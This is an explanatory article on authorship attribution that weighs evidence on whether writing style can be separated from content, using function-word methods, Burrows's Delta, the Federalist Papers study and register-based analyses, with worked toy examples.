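# What authorship attribution research reveals about whether style separates from content

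## What attribution measures, and what separation would mean

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text from how it is written. The analyst compares a text of unknown origin (the questioned text) with known writing by each of a set of candidates. Stamatatos (2009), in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*, dates statistical attribution to the nineteenth century, with a 1964 study of the disputed Federalist Papers as its landmark. Whether style separates from content is an old question, and it matters in practice for attribution because a program that has learned what a person usually writes about will name the wrong author once that person changes the subject.

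Authorship verification is the yes-or-no task of deciding whether two texts, or a text and a body of known writing, share an author. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in which organisers publish texts and teams submit software, has set both attribution and verification tasks. The organisers remark in *Authorship Verification 2015* (2015) that picking from a list of candidates may be "an unreasonably easy task", and that verification is closer to what forensic linguists face in practice. One reason is that a plain attribution program always returns somebody from the list, even when the real author isn't on it.

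### From a text to a list of numbers

Both tasks usually start with counting. A program turns the questioned text into a list of measurements, does the same for the known writing, and compares the lists. Burrows's Delta, a standard method, works on the most frequent words of a collection. For each word $i$ it takes the rate at which the word occurs in a text and converts it to $z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which that rate lies above or below the collection's average. The distance between texts $A$ and $B$ is then the average gap:

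$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|$$

A small $\Delta$ means similar habits. Without the conversion, ordinary variation in a word as common as "the" would outweigh everything else. Other methods train a classifier, which uses examples to learn which measurements distinguish the candidates, or a neural network, which computes its own list of numbers (a style embedding).

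Deciding what to count is harder. The traditional choice, as Kestemont (2014) explains in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, is function words, which are grammatical words such as "the" or "of", as opposed to content words such as "cat". They make up less than 0.04% of English vocabulary but over half of the words people use in daily speech, so even a short text supplies many observations. Everybody who writes in the language needs them, and a review of an oven uses "the" about as often as a review of a film does. Kestemont warns against overrating this independence from topic. Pronouns in particular vary with genre and narrative perspective.

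The other common choice is the character n-gram, a run of n consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. The word "baking" contains the 3-grams "bak", "aki", "kin" and "ing". The 3-gram "ing" mostly reflects grammar and appears in writing on any subject, while "bak" is more likely in writing about bread. A run like ", a" reflects punctuation habits. N-grams can therefore carry subject matter as well as style, which is easy to overlook because they look like meaningless fragments. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of work up to September 2026, gives the example of a writer whose known texts are all about theatre. The writer's profile will contain too much "th", so a classifier will tend to attribute anyone's texts about theatre or theory to that writer.

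Topic is a text's subject matter, such as action films or bread. Genre is its conventional form, such as a novel, an email or a review. A film review and an oven review share a genre but differ in topic. Register is the kind of language that goes with a situation's purpose, audience and medium. An engineer describes the same fault differently in a chat with a colleague and in a letter to a customer. Genre and register overlap in practice, and benchmarks often mix all three. PAN's fan-fiction tasks, for instance, changed the fandom between texts, which the organisers described as a mixture of topic and genre.

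Content includes more than topic. Two reviews of the same film share a topic but may make opposite claims about it. Most experiments vary only the topic, so most of the evidence on "style and content" is evidence on style and topic.

### Style as choice

Attribution has something to measure only if writers have choices in how they word things. Wang borrows an example from the stylistician David Hoover. Three people who have failed to hire help might each word it differently. One writes, "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her." Another says that they "could not find the right care-giver", and the third that the search "had us in a predicament". If a writer keeps making the same sort of choice, that habit can identify the writer.

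Hoover's sentences are not quite equivalent, though. "Care-giver" suggests nursing, which "attendant" need not. The version with "could not" means that people failed to find somebody, whereas people in a predicament may still find somebody later. "At a loss" adds a state of mind. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues set out linguists' strict standard for sameness: two variants have the same referential meaning if they are true in exactly the same situations. "Going" and "goin'" meet this standard, though they differ in what they suggest about the speaker, which sociolinguists call social meaning. Hoover's sentences arguably fail it, as do most rewordings longer than a word or two. So the idea of one fixed message in several wordings fits small choices better than large ones.

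Authorial style means the formal choices a writer makes repeatedly across different texts, so a single use of "predicament" is not evidence of it. Wang cautions that this definition leaves open how stable those choices are and how much they depend on the situation rather than the writer. Experiments are needed to answer both questions.

### Authorial style and attribute style

Much of the literature on language models uses "style" in a different sense. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) surveys attempts to rewrite a text in another style while preserving its content. Its opening example turns "Come and sit!" into "Please consider taking a seat." This changes the sentence's attribute style, in this case its formality, which is a nameable property that millions of writers share.

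The attribute treated as style can be as uncontroversial as formality, but Jin and colleagues also describe a looser, data-driven definition that most deep-learning work adopts. Given two collections of text, whatever they share is content and whatever differs is style. One widely used dataset consists of Yelp reviews sorted by star rating, so the "style" to be transferred is whether the customer liked the place. Turning "the soup was superb" into "the soup was dreadful" changes what the reviewer claims. Jin and colleagues concede that sentiment is closer to content, and their list of transfer tasks even includes topic, such as transfer between entertainment and politics. Under this definition, it makes little sense to ask whether style separates from content, because what counts as style may be content.

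Research on steering, which changes a model's output by adding a vector (a style direction) to its internal numbers during generation, mostly uses "style" in the attribute sense. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) gives positive and negative sentiment, joy and anger as examples of style categories. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) define style as "content-agnostic", a matter of how people say things rather than what they say, and then study six emotions. In one exception, *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) try to steer towards an individual writer. They argue that word choice, sentence rhythm, organisation and perspective combine in a way that no single attribute captures.

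Results about one sense of style don't automatically apply to the other. Two people can be equally informal yet easy to tell apart, and one person can be formal at work but not at home. As Wang points out, showing that a representation detects formality well does not prove that it can identify authors, or vice versa.

### A film reviewer who starts to cook

In this invented example, Dana and Ben post on the same website. Dana's known writing is all action film reviews, and Ben's is all recipes. For every 1,000 words, a program counts film words (such as "stunt" and "explosion"), kitchen words (such as "oven" and "simmer"), and the function word "which". It adds up the differences in these counts between a questioned text and each person's known writing, and attributes the text to the person with the smaller total.

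| Text | Film words | Kitchen words | "which" | Distance to Dana | Distance to Ben | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's known writing | 12 | 0 | 9 | – | – | – |
| Ben's known writing | 0 | 14 | 4 | – | – | – |
| New film review by Dana | 11 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 29 | Dana |
| Cooking post by Dana | 0 | 13 | 9 | 25 | 6 | Ben |
| Gardening post by Dana | 0 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 19 | Dana |
| Gardening post by Ben | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 14 | Ben |

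The program appears to work very well on new film reviews, but when Dana posts a recipe, it attributes the recipe to Ben by a wide margin. Dana still uses "which" as often as before, and a program that counted only that word would have attributed the recipe correctly (a gap of 0 to Dana and 5 to Ben). The recipe contained evidence of Dana's style, but the much larger quantity of film and kitchen vocabulary outweighed it.

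The problem is confounding, which means that two possible causes vary together, so either could explain the result. In the known writing, Dana's texts are all about action films and no one else's are. Adding more of these film reviews would not show whether the program had learned to recognize Dana's writing or the topic. A cross-topic test helps because the known writing and the questioned text are about different topics.

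The gardening rows are also a cross-topic test, and the program passes it even though it still counts film and kitchen words. Neither kind of word occurs in a post about roses, so the topic counts nearly cancel out and the count of "which" decides the result. The recipe was harder to attribute because another candidate's known writing was about cooking. How much a cross-topic test proves therefore depends on what the other candidates write about, which is easy to miss when a benchmark has "cross-topic" in its name.

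In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) used a change of topic to test why attribution fails, working with Guardian articles by 13 writers. They split the writers into two groups, trained a program on one topic for the first group and another for the second, and then swapped the topics for testing. If the program wrongly names a writer from the opposite group, topic probably caused the error. If it names the wrong writer from the right group, topic didn't mislead it, but it still failed to tell two writers apart. An ordinary cross-topic test doesn't distinguish these errors, because both lower the same score.

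### Accuracy, chance and AUC

Attribution results are usually reported as accuracy, the share of questioned texts for which the program names the right author. Accuracy means little without the number of candidates. If all candidates contribute equally many texts, guessing is right 50% of the time with two candidates and 5% of the time with twenty. Wang cites a study that placed the right blogger first among 100,000 in 20% of cases, when guessing would do so in 0.001%. In another study that Wang cites, accuracy for the same representation fell from near 100% with two candidates to 46% with 10,000. The 46% is more impressive because guessing among 10,000 would be right only 0.01% of the time.

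The chance score also changes when some authors have more texts than others. If nine in ten questioned texts are by Ben, a program that always answers "Ben" scores 90%. Verification studies often avoid this by balancing the cases. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2014* (2014) used equal numbers of same-author and different-author problems, so guessing gives 50%. Scores below chance can also be informative. If we test the program described earlier only on Dana's recipes and Ben's film reviews, it will get every one wrong, which strongly suggests that it is tracking the subject.

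A verifier normally gives each pair of texts a score, and someone has to choose how high a score counts as "same author". AUC (area under the curve, sometimes written AUROC) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the chance that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair. Suppose three same-author pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three different-author pairs score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Comparing each same-author pair with each different-author pair gives nine comparisons. The 0.9 is higher in all three of its comparisons, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher in two, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the proportion of same-author pairs, and a perfect verifier gets 1.

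Neither measure shows why a program succeeds. Wang mentions a model that used only content words and reached an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark labeled cross-topic.

### Three claims about separation

People who say that style separates from content may be making any of these claims:

1. Stable features: some measurement of a text, such as the rate of "which", does not vary with topic.
2. Recognisable authors: a method can still identify a writer when the topic changes.
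3. Content-free representations: some set of numbers computed from a text holds its style without holding its content.

A feature can be stable without identifying an author. Suppose a third reviewer, Eli, also uses "which" nine times per 1,000 words. The rate is still stable across topics, but it can't be used to tell Dana from Eli. A quantity that was the same for all writers on all subjects would be perfectly stable but useless for attribution. Conversely, a method may recognise authors without any fully stable feature if it combines many measurements that each vary a little with topic but in ways that mostly cancel out. Wang goes further and argues that topic-independence is a property of a feature together with its encoding, the scoring rule and the texts chosen for the test, rather than of the feature itself. The toy program supports this on a small scale: the same count of "which"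 decides the result for the gardening posts but is far outweighed in the recipe.

An author can also be recognisable from a representation that includes information about content. Similarly, a friend's handwriting may be unmistakable on both a shopping list and a love letter, even though the two pages have different content. The toy program's three numbers are enough to identify both gardeners, and two of the three are topic counts.

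Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti found something similar in trained networks when they built *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings. On verification pairs chosen so that topic didn't help, two embeddings, LUAR-CRUD and StyleDistance, had similarly modest AUCs of 0.61 and 0.62. Another task was to match texts by style when a decoy shared the same subject. StyleDistance was right 44.2% of the time and LUAR-CRUD only 10.6%. StyleDistance had an advantage because it had trained on two of that task's eleven datasets, but the gap is large. Going by these figures, how well an embedding recognises authors is a poor guide to how much it depends on content.

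Testing whether a representation is free of content requires a different kind of experiment, which looks for the content directly. *Style or Content?* (2026) describes one that uses the same passages written in several styles. The experimenters freeze a trained style classifier, take the numbers it computes internally for a passage in one style, and check whether a linear transformation of them is enough to find the same passage in another style. If it is, the numbers still contain information about content, however well the classifier sorts styles. A failed search is weaker evidence that the content is absent, because a more complex transformation might still find it.

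A representation might pass every such search and still not identify anyone. A single formality score, for example, would contain very little content and would capture style in the attribute sense, but it could hardly distinguish Dana from everyone else who writes casually about films.

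## The case that style separates from content

The argument for separation starts from the choices that a subject leaves open. Writing about bread is hard to do without the word "flour", but the writer can still choose between "on" and "upon", or between a semicolon and a full stop to separate two statements. Such choices come up too often for writers to think about most of them, so they rely on habit. If a habit has nothing to do with bread, it should reappear when the same person writes about roses.

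Koppel, Akiva and Dagan used this reasoning in 2003 to decide what to count. Gamon's *Linguistic correlates of style* (2004) notes that their measure captures the extent to which an item could be replaced by another of similar meaning. "Upon" should score high, because a writer could nearly always have used "on" instead. "Flour" should score low, since a writer uses it mostly because the recipe contains flour.

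Gamon holds one of the strongest versions of this view, that style is a matter of form and that anyone analysing it should use only properties that don't depend on content. Gamon tested this on five novels by the three Brontë sisters, shuffling each sister's sentences and cutting them into artificial documents of 20 sentences. The program counted function words, sequences of parts of speech, and grammatical and semantic structures. It treated all personal pronouns as one word, since "he" and "she" reflect who the characters are. It identified the right sister for 97.6% of documents, compared with 45.8% for always guessing Charlotte, and easily beat a program that counted pairs and triples of actual words. Form is therefore enough to tell these books apart, but the result is weaker evidence that style separates from content, because the training and test sentences came from the same novels.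 Emily's all came from *Wuthering Heights*, so the program could have relied on quirks of that book rather than her habits as an author.

Other proponents make weaker claims. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) wanted words whose rates are "nearly invariant under change of topic", and expected to have to search for them. Kestemont calls comparisons based on function words only relatively independent of content. Burrows, who invented Delta, instead proposed in 2007 that evidence of authorship "pervades whatever anybody writes", as Nerbonne (2007) reports in *The Exact Analysis of Text*. That is a claim about recognising authors, and it could be true even if style and content were thoroughly mixed.

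### The disputed Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published a series of anonymous essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written 12 of them. Their writing is hard to tell apart by obvious measures. Their sentences average 34.55 and 34.59 words, which led Mosteller and Wallace to call the two men "practically twins" in some respects.

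Small words distinguish them much better. *An Accessible Python based Author Identification Process* recounted the words in *The Federalist* and reports the following rates per 1,000 words. The totals are sums of the rates for each pair.

| Word | Hamilton | Madison | Disputed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| upon | 3.012 | 0.161 | 0.112 |
| on | 3.037 | 6.817 | 7.077 |
| *upon and on together* | 6.049 | 6.978 | 7.189 |
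| while | 0.291 | 0 | 0 |
| whilst | 0.008 | 0.277 | 0.337 |
| *while and whilst together* | 0.299 | 0.277 | 0.337 |

The totals in this table best support the separation view. Hamilton and Madison used the preposition, in either form, about equally often, but Hamilton wrote "upon" half the time and Madison about 2% of the time. The share in the disputed papers is also about 2%. "While" and "whilst" show the same pattern. "On" and "upon" aren't always interchangeable ("on the other hand" is a fixed phrase), but it is hard to see how a difference in subject could produce this pattern.

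By contrast, the rate of "war" in both men's writing depends on whether a paper is about armies or, say, voting. It ranges from zero in many papers to more than 14 per 1,000 words in a few. Mosteller and Wallace called such words "contextual" and considered them dangerous, because a high rate of "war" in a disputed paper would mostly show that the paper was about war. They went through an index of 6,700 words and threw out "law", "executive" and most concrete nouns and verbs, along with words too rare to be useful.

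A preliminary study let them check this judgement. They chose and weighted words using about half of the known papers, then measured how many standard deviations apart the same words put the two authors in the other half. The separation for "upon" rose from 3.3 in the first half to 3.8 in the second. For a group made up mainly of common function words, it fell from 3.5 to 2.5. For a group of more meaningful words, including "innovation", "vigor" and "voice", it fell from 2.7 to 0.9. Words chosen because they work well on one set of papers usually do worse on another, so some decline was expected, but the meaningful words declined far more than the function words.

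To combine the evidence of several words, Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising odds from data. They illustrate it with "also", using simplified rates of 0.25 per 1,000 words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. Suppose a 2,000-word paper contains "also" four times. If each man's uses fall at random around his usual rate (a Poisson distribution), the chance of exactly four is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison. The count therefore favours Madison by about 10 to 1, and a reader with no prior opinion should give those odds. A historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour him, but only by about 100 to 1.

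Each further word multiplies the odds again. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

$$\log(\text{final odds})=\log(\text{initial odds})+\sum_i\left[x_i\log\frac{\mu_{iH}}{\mu_{iM}}-w\,(\mu_{iH}-\mu_{iM})\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs, $w$ is the paper's length in thousands of words, and $\mu_{iH}$ and $\mu_{iM}$ are the two authors' rates per thousand words. The odds are for Hamilton over Madison. The four uses of "also" contribute $4\log 0.5+0.5=-2.27$. Suppose the same paper never uses "upon", whose rates are 3 for Hamilton and 1/6 for Madison. The first term is zero, and the second gives $-2\times(3-0.167)=-5.67$, or about 290 to 1 for Madison. So the absence of one word can be much stronger evidence than the presence of another. Together the two words give $-7.94$, or about 2,800 to 1 for Madison.

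Odds like these depend on assumptions. Adding the terms treats the words as independent, and Mosteller and Wallace estimated that this required a correction of about 9%. The Poisson calculation also assumes that an author uses each word at a steady rate. That assumption worked well for "upon" and "an" but badly for "may" and "his", whose rates varied more within one author's work. Mosteller and Wallace therefore relied more on the negative binomial distribution, which lets the rate vary from one piece of writing to the next. For one Hamilton essay, changing the distribution altered the odds by a factor of 22,000.

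The final calculation used 30 words and identified the right author for all 98 papers of known authorship, although the word rates had come from those same papers. It attributed all 12 disputed papers to Madison. After various discounts, the odds for Madison were lowest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, and next lowest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace warned against taking the larger figures literally, since the model can't allow for a counting blunder or heavy revision by the other man. The most ordinary words did best, which they had not expected. Eight of them ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together contributed more than "upon" did.

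The known papers included essays from outside *The Federalist*, written over a quarter of a century, so the words had stayed reliable across some change of subject, but all the papers were political prose by two men. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that pronouns and auxiliary verbs are dangerously contextual and that other function words are "not entirely safe". They advised collecting known writing from varied sources so that analysts can find and drop the unstable words.

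### Burrows's Delta

Burrows designed Delta to compare a text with many candidate authors at once. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* describes the original demonstration, which used the 150 most frequent words in a collection of verse by 25 English Restoration poets. Because the words are chosen by frequency, nobody has to decide which ones are stylistic, and the most common words are mostly function words.

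The calculation starts from relative frequencies, so 16 uses of "which" in 2,000 words become 8 per 1,000. It then converts these to z-scores and averages the gaps between the questioned text and each candidate. The candidates in this invented example are Dana, the reviewer, and Ben, the recipe writer. Frequencies are per 1,000 words, and the averages come from a larger collection of posts on their website.

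| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Dana | Ben | Questioned text | z, Dana | z, Ben | z, questioned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 65 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| of | 30 | 4 | 34 | 26 | 32 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| which | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 8 | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

$$\Delta(\text{Dana})=\frac{1.5+0.5+0.5}{3}\approx0.83\qquad\Delta(\text{Ben})=\frac{0.5+1.5+2}{3}\approx1.33$$

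Dana has the smaller distance, so Delta attributes the text to Dana. Using raw frequencies would have pointed to Ben, whose total difference is 15, against Dana's 18. Most of Dana's 18 comes from a gap of 15 in "the", which is only one and a half standard deviations, while Ben's gap of 4 in "which" is two standard deviations.

Delta ranks candidate authors but doesn't give the probability that each one wrote the text, and the scores can be close. Laramée (2018) applied it with 30 words to Federalist No. 64, which historians attribute to Jay because a draft survived in his papers. Jay ranked first at 1.535, ahead of Madison at 1.609 and Hamilton at 1.768. But the 12 disputed papers, treated as a separate author, scored 1.537, and a difference of 0.002 is too small to settle a real dispute.

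Evert and colleagues (2017) compared versions of Delta and found that normalising vector length mattered most. A text's z-scores form a vector, and the vector's length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dana's vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+4}\approx2.45$. Dividing every z-score by this length keeps the pattern of high and low values but removes their overall strength.

Suppose Dana writes a text with z-scores of −0.5, +0.5 and +1, each half of Dana's usual score. A third candidate, Fay, has scores close to average: 0, 0 and +0.5. Plain Delta puts the text at 0.67 from Dana and 0.5 from Fay, so it attributes the text to Fay. After normalisation, the text and Dana's known writing have identical vectors, so the distance between them is zero.

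This suggests that much of the author signal lies in which words a writer uses more or less often than other people, and less in the size of those differences. If so, the separation view can hold even if some word rates change with the subject. Dana could use "which" less in recipes than in reviews and still be recognisable, as long as the overall pattern stayed the same. However, normalisation does not remove content. Laramée notes that scholars have recommended using anywhere from 100 to 1,000 frequent words, and a list of 1,000 will normally include many nouns and verbs. A writer who keeps returning to one subject can have a very consistent pattern for that reason alone.

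### Why function words should work

Function words are frequent, every writer needs them, and topic has relatively little influence on them. Kestemont adds that writers seem to have little conscious control over them, which matters especially in cases of forgery. Before Mosteller and Wallace, scholars often attributed works using checklists of striking features, such as an unusual noun. An imitator is likely to notice and copy the same features, but few people would think to copy how often a writer uses "of".

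Argamon and Levitan, in *Measuring the Usefulness of Function Words for Authorship Attribution*, say writers lack control over function words because the words are so frequent and play a grammatical role. In tests on 633 chapters from 20 novels, they also found that single frequent words identified authors more accurately than pairs of adjacent or nearby words. As in the Brontë experiment, the program could learn from other chapters of the same novel, so the result helps compare the features but doesn't show that they still identify authors when the subject changes.

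The claim that writers use function words unconsciously has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. Kestemont could find direct evidence only for reading. When asked to count the letter "f" in a sentence that contains six, most people find four or five because they miss the ones in "of". Many also overlook the repeated word in "Paris in the the spring", though Kestemont says they would notice it if the repeated word were "spring". But people might pay more attention to function words when they write than when they read.

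Because personal pronouns depend so much on genre and perspective, many analysts delete them before analysis. The case also needs restating for languages other than English. Rybicki and Eder found that Delta did relatively poorly on Latin and Polish, where word endings often express what English expresses with separate words. Latin can express "with a sword" as the single word "ensi", and a count of function words would miss the ending that means "with". Kestemont therefore proposes counting all grammatical elements, which psycholinguists call "functors", whether or not they are separate words. The importance of functors would also explain why character n-grams succeed despite picking up subject matter, since many of them capture grammatical endings. The hypothesis is useful because it locates style in grammatical choice rather than in a particular list of English words.

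### Different writers with the same task

Another argument for separation comes from holding content constant and checking whether writers can still be told apart. Wang summarises an experiment by Baayen and colleagues (2002), in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts, in three genres and on fixed topics. The task was to identify which of two students had written a text, in comparisons matched for topic and genre, so chance accuracy was 50%. The frequencies of 60 function words gave 81.5% accuracy, and those of 50 function words and eight punctuation marks gave 88.1%. The punctuation result supports the argument well because a text's topic rarely determines whether the writer uses a comma or a dash.

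These students probably had similar backgrounds, and none of them had a subject of their own, so the program must have found something besides topic. But this design also meant that no student was in Ben's position, with known writing full of the vocabulary of somebody else's questioned text. The program also got roughly one decision in eight wrong, even with only two candidates to choose from.

Barlow (2013) studied six White House press secretaries, who all had the same job and spoke in the same register. According to Wang, they were still "clearly recognisable", with preferences that lasted for at least a year or two. Their job is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between them. The finding doesn't establish whether they would also have been recognisable in their personal letters.

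Barlow and Nini (2025) come closest to studying "the same content in different words". They had 18 writers summarise one source text twice, thirty days apart. Each writer produced at least one run of seven to nine characters, about the length of "in which", that appeared in both of their own summaries and nowhere else in the data. The result is striking because all 36 summaries had the same source. But even a short text contains so many such runs that each writer has plenty of chances to repeat one that nobody else happens to use. Some writers may also have remembered their earlier wording. Barlow and Nini don't regard these strings as fingerprints. According to Wang, they conclude that a writer's individuality lies in the combination of many core grammatical constructions.

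That conclusion fits well with the Federalist study, where the evidence came from many words, most of them individually weak, and with the importance of the overall pattern in Delta. It is also more plausible than the idea that each writer has a few secret trademarks. But the subject stayed the same in Barlow and Nini's experiment, and the two sides of the debate disagree about what happens when the subject changes.

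### What should happen when the subject changes

If style separates from content, the use of "the", "of", "which" and commas in Dana's recipes should resemble their use in Dana's reviews much more than their use in Ben's recipes. Replacing words like "flour" and "oven" with blanks before the analysis should do little harm to attribution, and may improve it.

The versions of this view allow for different amounts of change when a writer moves to a new topic. If style is wholly independent of content, as Gamon's definition requires, attribution accuracy should hardly fall when the topic changes but the genre stays the same. Mosteller and Wallace's position allows for a loss of accuracy, which should shrink once the analyst has removed unstable words and gathered known writing on several subjects. If style lies in a combination of features, many individual rates can shift, as long as they don't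 all shift towards the same rival candidate. One direct test is an experiment in which 21 students each wrote on the same six topics. All of the versions would be in doubt if a change of topic regularly altered a writer's grammatical habits as much as those habits differ between writers.

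## The case that style and content cannot be fully separated

The choice between "on" and "upon" suits the separation view because it makes almost no difference to what a sentence means. Many other choices affect meaning at least a little. "Ben sold Dana the oven" and "Dana bought the oven from Ben" are true in the same situations, but a complaint about Ben would probably use the first and a post about Dana's new kitchen the second.

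Geoffrey Leech and Mick Short describe two traditional views of literary style in their textbook *Style in Fiction* (1981). Dualists believe that a writer can express the same content in different ways, and that style is the choice among them. Monists believe that form and content are inseparable, so any change of wording changes what the text says. Dualism is easiest to believe about practical prose, such as two witnesses' descriptions of a burglary, which a detective can check for agreement even though the wording differs. Monism is more convincing for poetry, since a paraphrase of a poem usually loses most of what people read it for. Part of the disagreement is about whether "content" means only the events described or also includes emphasis and point of view, which can differ between two accounts of the same burglary.

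Attribution researchers have mostly taken the dualist view that style can be separated from content. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, compares this view to a picture with a filter over it, where the picture is the meaning and the filter is the style. Nini rejects this model and thinks of style as the interaction of a person or group with a particular situation.

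### When two wordings mean the same thing

Sociolinguists met a similar problem when they began to count grammatical choices. William Labov, who developed their standard method of comparing variants, required the variants to have "sameness of (cognitive) meaning", as *Syntactic variation and dialect divergence* notes. Pairs like "going" and "goin'" easily meet this requirement because they differ only in pronunciation. Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, objected to extending the method to grammar. Unlike pronunciations, words and constructions have meanings, so a researcher has to show that two of them are equivalent rather than assume it.

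According to Menéndez, Labov had supervised Lavandera's doctoral thesis on verb endings in Spanish clauses beginning with "si" ("if"). In Buenos Aires, some people say "si tendría tiempo" for "if I had time", where the standard form is "si tuviera tiempo". The first is a stereotype of uneducated speech, so the pair looks like "goin'" and "going". But verb endings in such clauses can also indicate how likely the speaker thinks something is, as in the English "if you need help" and "if you needed help". Somebody who often uses the second form may have a tentative manner or may just be talking about less likely events, and counting the endings can't show which.

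Lavandera starts from Labov's question of why anyone says anything, and reads "why" as "what for". On this approach, researchers should require only that variants serve comparable purposes, and expect the remaining differences in meaning to affect which variant people choose.

This is a serious objection to defining style as whatever varies while the meaning stays exactly the same, but it matters less for attribution. If Dana writes "if you needed help" where most people write "if you need help", and does so in reviews, recipes and gardening posts, the habit helps identify Dana even though the two forms differ in meaning. The objection does not settle whether people's habits are that consistent.

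### Purpose and grammar

Most attribution methods are even further from Labov's standard than a study of "if" clauses. A sociolinguist would count "swam" as a share of all uses of "swam" and "swimmed", which keeps the meaning constant. Burrows's Delta and similar methods instead count each word as a share of all the words in the text. Grieve (2023) points out in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* that it is hard to say what a writer could have used in place of "the", "it" or "of".

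Grieve accepts that stylometry, the statistical study of style, can tell authors apart, but finds the usual explanations of why it works inadequate. Calling function words frequent and grammatical only describes them. It is doubtful that people use them unconsciously in carefully edited prose, and unconscious habits needn't be unique to one author. Grieve instead proposes that authors write in slightly different registers, even when they have the same job and readers.

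In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 grammatical features in 481 texts from 23 spoken and written registers of British English, and looked for features whose rates rose and fell together. He explained these groups of features by what people were using language to do. Speakers in a face-to-face conversation can see the same things, so pronouns are often enough to identify what they mean. People telling a story recount past events in which the same characters keep appearing, so they use many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns. Writers who need to fit a lot of information into a sentence use more nouns, with adjectives and prepositional phrases attached to them.

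This can happen even when the topic stays the same. Dana might write, "My neighbour put a loaf in the oven and forgot about it. She said the smoke woke her," or, "The most common cause of burning is the position of the loaf in the oven." Both are about burnt bread, but the anecdote needs "it", "she" and "her", while the explanation needs "of" twice. A program that counted only function words would find a difference between the two passages even after every kitchen word was deleted.

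### The two columnists

Grieve tested the register account on two British newspaper columnists, Charles Moore and William Hague. Both wrote conservative political columns for the *Daily Telegraph*, and they are similar in age, class and education. Grieve collected 130 articles by each and analysed them twice. The first analysis applied a standard technique, principal component analysis, to the 50 most common function words. It found words whose rates tended to rise and fall together and combined them into a score for each article, without using information about who wrote it. Grieve then checked whether the scores separated the two men. The second analysis applied a related technique to 66 of Biber's grammatical features.

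| | Function words | Grammatical features |
|---|---|---|
| More typical of Moore | "was", "he", "his", "she", "her", "I", "which" | past tense, third-person pronouns, verbs such as "say" |
| More typical of Hague | "be", "to", "will", "and", "with", "or" | nouns such as "immigration" formed from verbs, prepositional phrases, infinitives, "will" and "would" |
| Moore's articles on Moore's side of zero | 91.5% | 94.6% |
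| Hague's articles on Hague's side of zero | 94.6% | 96.2% |

In Grieve's interpretation, Moore tends to make a point by telling a story, and Hague by setting out an argument. One of Moore's columns recalls a conversation with a Frenchwoman at a dinner in Paris, while one of Hague's argues that immigration threatens the European Union more than the eurozone's problems do. A writer needs "was" and "she" to tell a story, and "will" and "be" to argue about the future, so counting common words divides the columns in the same way as counting grammatical features. Both men used both methods, and Grieve stresses that their articles are more alike than different.

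The two scores had a correlation of −0.90 across the 260 articles. The correlation is negative only because the analyses put Moore at opposite ends of their scales. If each author's scores follow a bell curve, any two measures that separate the authors this well would have a correlation of roughly 0.7, ignoring the sign, from the separation alone. The higher figure suggests that largely the same articles by Moore score as most like Hague's in both analyses. Some of this agreement was inevitable, since both analyses count "it", and any count of third-person pronouns includes "he" and "her".

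Other research supports Grieve's premise that a single kind of writing can contain several registers. *Linguistic variation within registers* found that language varies with the situation even within one register category. In *Register and the dual nature of functional correspondence*, Egbert, Biber and colleagues (2024) explained more of the variation between texts when they considered each text's situation as well as its category. Function words also distinguish academic disciplines, which Ringler (2020), in *Rhetorical interpretation of stylometry methods in disciplinary writing*, relates to differences in how the humanities and the sciences produce knowledge.

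A dispute about an Austrian novel suggests that narrative point of view can mislead an attribution. Untner and Hall had attributed *Josefine Mutzenbacher*, a pornographic novel published anonymously in 1906, to Ernst Klein. Their result held even when they used only the 50 most frequent words. In *Stylometry and pornographic novels*, Rebora and Salgaro (2025) repeated the analysis with Klein and Felix Salten, who wrote *Bambi*, as the main candidates. They found that the words favouring Klein most were "mir", "mich" and "ich" (forms of "me" and "I"). The disputed novel has a first-person narrator, as did 10 of the 16 text samples from Klein but only 3 of the 27 from Salten. When they removed personal pronouns, the difference between the candidates was no longer statistically significant. The result was also inconclusive when they kept the pronouns but left out the first-person books.

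Deleting pronouns, as many analysts do, would have helped with the novel, but it would leave in place Hague's higher rates of "to", "will" and "with". Differences in register may therefore remain a problem even with a better list of excluded words.

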